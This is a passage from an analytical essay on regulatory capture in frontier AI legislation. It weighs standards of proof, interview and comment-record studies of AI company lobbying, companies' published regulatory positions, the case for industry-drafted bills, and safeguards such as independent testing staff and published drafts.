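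Kwak's main case is financial regulation before the crisis that began in 2007. In 2003 the federal regulator of national banks proposed to exempt them from more state laws. It received over 2,700 comment letters. Most of those that weren't form letters opposed the plan, but the regulator kept the central provision. Kwak accepts that capture is hard to prove here. There were plausible arguments for deregulation at the time, and a bad outcome doesn't show that the decision was unreasonable. He later conceded, in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), that regulatory decisions always have more than one possible cause.

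### What counts as proof

Carpenter and Moss propose that anyone who alleges capture should show three things:

1. what the public interest requires, stated clearly enough for someone to dispute it
2. a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's
3. deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

Showing that a company benefited from a rule isn't enough to prove capture, because every rule benefits someone. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasting, which protected existing stations from competition. Scholars came to regard this as a classic case of capture. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to the same book, report that a closer look found no sign of improper pressure from broadcasters. Every major group, including listeners, had supported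 the decision.

Proof that a company wrote a bill shows that industry acted, but it doesn't establish what the public interest required or that policy moved away from it. Anthropic wrote its 2026 draft, but Congress hasn't passed it, so no policy has shifted. If Congress enacted only the draft's sections on containment failure and automated research, the public would probably be safer, even though a company had written part of the law.

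Industry drafting also makes a shift harder to detect, because there is no earlier text to compare with, as there is when lobbyists weaken a senator's bill. Engstrom (2013) points out that a claim of capture depends on a counterfactual, here the law that would have passed without the company's draft. A rival bill is often the best available substitute for that law, and Anthropic's draft can be compared with the FRONTIER Act. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using existing statutes as a measure of the public interest. That works for judging an agency that ignores its statute, but not when the statute itself is under suspicion.

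A California bill on training data comes closer to meeting the standard. The bill aimed to protect consumers by making developers disclose what data they had used, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026). Committee amendments reduced the requirement from "a description" to "a high-level summary". Opponents then objected that disclosure could hinder competition and that the bill defined AI too broadly, and the Senate limited the bill to generative AI. The purpose, changes and objections are all on record, but to complete the case for capture, a critic would still have to show that fuller disclosure would have helped consumers more than it harmed developers.

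Capture also varies in degree. Let *B* be a law's benefits, *K* its ordinary costs and *C* what the public loses through capture. In the simplest version of Moss and Carpenter's test, capture is weak if

*B* − *K* − *C* ≥ 0

and strong if the total is negative. A law with benefits of 10, ordinary costs of 3 and a loss of 4 through capture is still worth 3, so repealing it would be a mistake. But this compares the law with no regulation at all, which is the wrong comparison for a federal law that overrides state laws. If the state laws were worth 5 to the public and the federal law that displaced them was worth 3, the capture would count as weak even though the public had lost 2.

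It is reasonable to demand proof of deliberate action before accusing a company of capture, but too strict to demand it before adopting safeguards. If Wagner is right that a flood of information can distort a rule by accident, the public loses as much as it would if someone had planned the distortion.

### How AI companies influence policy

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with experts about how companies were influencing American AI policy. The researchers held 17 online interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. They showed each expert a table of possible mechanisms and asked which were most relevant. Most of the interviewees worked at universities, think tanks or advocacy groups, and two were current or former congressional staff. The researchers did not contact anyone affiliated with a company that develops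 general-purpose AI models.

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Promoting a company's own safety policy as the default for regulation |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Influence through academics | 10 | Funding laboratories that also need the company's computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of a model, or publicising only its good uses |
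| Status | 7 | Officials' wish to be close to well-known executives |
| Influence through the media | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |

Agenda-setting matters most for drafting. Interviewees worried that voluntary policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy were setting the terms for later regulation. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they have better data and legislators feel they are losing. Only one interviewee raised information overload, the mechanism Wagner describes, perhaps because agencies had written few AI rules by then.

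Most of the interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They were more afraid of weak rules, or none, than of rules that would keep competitors out. Only three discussed using AI policy to affect competition.

The counts show which channels experts thought important, but not how much each one changed any law. The sample was small and not random, the table may have prompted some answers, and company staff might have described the same meetings differently. The interviews also predate the state laws in California, New York and Illinois. Interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. This matters for the standard of proof because people who disagree this much about the public interest will also disagree about when a company has subverted it.

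Later research uses public records instead of interviews. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, searched news articles about large AI events for signs of corporate influence. They identified 27 patterns, with techniques resembling those of tobacco, drug and oil companies, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. News coverage favours public, controversial conduct, so this method can show that companies use a tactic but not how often it succeeds.

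Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested more directly for information capture, in which companies use comments to bury agencies in evidence. They analysed 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Companies doing this would be expected to cite many sources, but comments of the same length from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many as those from businesses. Trade associations cited over three times as many legal sources as businesses did, so companies may leave some of the detailed legal argument to them.

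This is decent evidence against information capture through written comments, but it doesn't cover what companies tell officials in private. Companies could also have a large information advantage and still cite very little, because their unpublished test results would probably not appear as citations.

### Too weak, or too costly for small developers

People who worry about capture in AI fear two opposite results. Large developers might weaken the rules that apply to them, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. Or they might support rules so costly that small or open developers can't compete, the kind of capture that concerned Stigler. Carpenter and Moss think corrosive capture has been the more plausible danger in recent decades, and they name federal preemption of state law as one of its tools.

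The evidence for corrosive capture of frontier AI law is suggestive but incomplete. California's SB 53 has stated aims, and late amendments weakened it after companies lobbied, but nobody has published a record linking a particular company's request to a particular cut. Such records exist for the change in how the European code treats discrimination, but the chairs also had a respectable reason for making it.

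There is less evidence that large developers have used safety laws to shut out small ones. The state acts impose their heavier duties only on companies with large revenues. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run costs a billion dollars. Even *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, accepts that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. It adds that many other groups threatened by AI, such as lawyers, media companies and universities, could try to sway such a regulator.

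Informal approval could still exclude small developers, and some of them feared that the unpublished White House framework would. Nolan found that companies working with open models didn't know whether they could submit those models for review.

Rules about shutting models down are harder to judge. A duty to switch off every copy of a dangerous model would put little burden on a closed developer, but would make open release nearly impossible, because nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. A closed developer that lobbied for this duty would be helping itself, but the duty could still be in the public interest, because a dangerous model that can't be recalled also puts the public at risk. Whether the duty amounts to capture depends on how dangerous the models are, and regulators can't judge that from the lobbyist's motive.

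The positions that companies have published show where their interests diverge. Pielemeier and colleagues compare five of them; Microsoft's dates from 2023.

| Company | Control over release | Outside checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | A new agency that could block a model | Independent assessors, with random assignment as one option |
| OpenAI | A stronger federal testing centre, with no position on blocking | Independent audits |
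| Google | Developers certify their own models | Annual audits, at first of whether a company followed its own process |
| Microsoft | Licences for models and for the data centres that train them | Testing as part of the licence |
| Meta | No pre-release review, but government access to partly trained models | Not mentioned |

Microsoft's licences would probably be the hardest requirement for a newcomer to meet, while Meta's approach would create the fewest obstacles for any company. Google's audits could be weak and also shut out smaller companies if they had to buy them too, because a check on paperwork can be expensive and still miss a dangerous model.

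Outsiders can also compare a private draft with published positions. Anthropic's public proposals included random assignment of assessors, but its draft bill let developers choose their own. That difference is a good reason to ask who removed the idea and why, though it doesn't prove bad faith, particularly as Amodei says he never read the bill.

### The argument for letting companies write

Supporters of industry drafting can admit that companies are self-interested and still want them to write the first draft. They argue that only companies understand their systems, that badly written technical rules do harm, and that companies obey rules they helped to write.

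The claim about knowledge is largely true today. Moss and Carpenter describe work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty on industries so complex that regulators have to rely on companies for information. The resulting rules may favour the industry, but in some cases they still serve the public better than a ban or no regulation would. But officials can get the information without letting companies write the rules. They can require disclosure, or hold technical workshops and then write the rules themselves, as the European chairs did. Part of the companies' advantage comes from withholding information, so a disclosure law would reduce that advantage. As *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out, the dominant companies that supply this expertise also have interests of their own.

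Bad technical rules cause harm. A threshold based only on computing power can miss a dangerous small model and burden a harmless large one, and an engineer might well notice this before a legislator does. This is a good reason to have engineers check a draft, but a weaker reason to have their employer write it, because a company has little incentive to point out mistakes in its favour. Developers had nothing to gain, for example, from drawing attention to the gap in California's rule on stolen weights. Company drafts also contain mistakes, as Amodei admitted about the preemption clause in Anthropic's draft.

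Negotiated rulemaking and the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme give the claim about compliance little support. Companies may also obey a rule they wrote because it only requires what they already do, in which case full compliance could leave everyone no safer than before. The former congressional staffer in Wei and colleagues' study suggested that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law to avoid new costs while competitors have to match those practices.

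So the argument supports showing companies a draft early and taking their technical corrections seriously. Supporters of industry authorship would also have to show that nobody else could write a workable text, even with the companies' help. The European code is strong evidence against this, since independent experts wrote it and most of the leading developers signed. Industry drafting is easier to defend when a legislature has no staff and would otherwise have no text, and when the companies involved have opposing interests, as insurers and ride-hailing firms did.

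### How well the safeguards work

The best-supported safeguard against capture is government staff who can test models themselves. Moss and Carpenter report a comparison of federal agencies in which the Food and Drug Administration and two other health regulators stayed more independent of industry than the bureau that oversees gun dealers. These three had built up their own scientific expertise. The agencies differ in many other ways, so the Gujarat trial is better evidence that independent checking matters. Even there, repeat measurements were only one part of the reform. The 737 MAX shows what can happen when a regulator knows too little to question a company's account. Testing staff may leave for better-paid jobs in the industry, so McCarty recommends giving experts careers that don't depend on the companies they regulate.

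Publishing drafts is also worthwhile, but it doesn't give everyone equal influence. Research that Tran and colleagues review finds that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, disproportionately influence final rules. In one of the studies, which covers 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, agencies made no accompanying change to the binding text about two-thirds of the times they cited a public comment. Published drafts mainly help by letting outsiders see what changed and object in time, as critics of the European code did. To stop comments from overwhelming an agency, Wagner would make participants filter the information they send.

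Disclosing who wrote a draft is easy, but it has a mixed record and seems to help most when it reaches people who can still change the text. The House passed the 2013 derivatives bill even after reporters had exposed Citigroup's part in it. Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency requirements would be enough to curb industry influence. But within three days of Politico publishing the draft, Anthropic promised to revise its preemption clause. Moss and Carpenter cite research on the early twentieth century, when lawmakers were more likely to depart from their usual votes after investigative journalism on an issue.

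The evidence for balanced committees is weaker, because the studies of negotiated rulemaking don't establish that the public got better rules. Appointing public-interest members may not be enough. Research in the same volume suggests that consumer representatives are effective when they share a clear focus and have both expertise and legitimacy. A committee on frontier AI would therefore probably have to pay for technical staff to work for its public-interest members.

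An agency's power to update rules can correct mistakes, but it can also make corrosive capture easier. Carpenter and Moss think that an agency's decision to weaken a rule is more likely to qualify as capture than a legislature's, because voters have not approved it. The evidence is mostly individual cases, such as the failed chemicals act of 1976. Any such power should let the agency both tighten and weaken rules, which the FRONTIER Act's power over thresholds does not. The agency should also have to publish its reasons and defend them in court. Courts are a limited check, though, because they act only after the agency has decided and only if someone with the right to sue does so.

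Expiry dates have the weakest support and can backfire, as the dispute over renewing the EPA's fees suggests. The effect depends on what expires. If a federal law's preemption clause expired while developers' duties continued, the companies that want uniform rules would have to persuade Congress to renew the clause.
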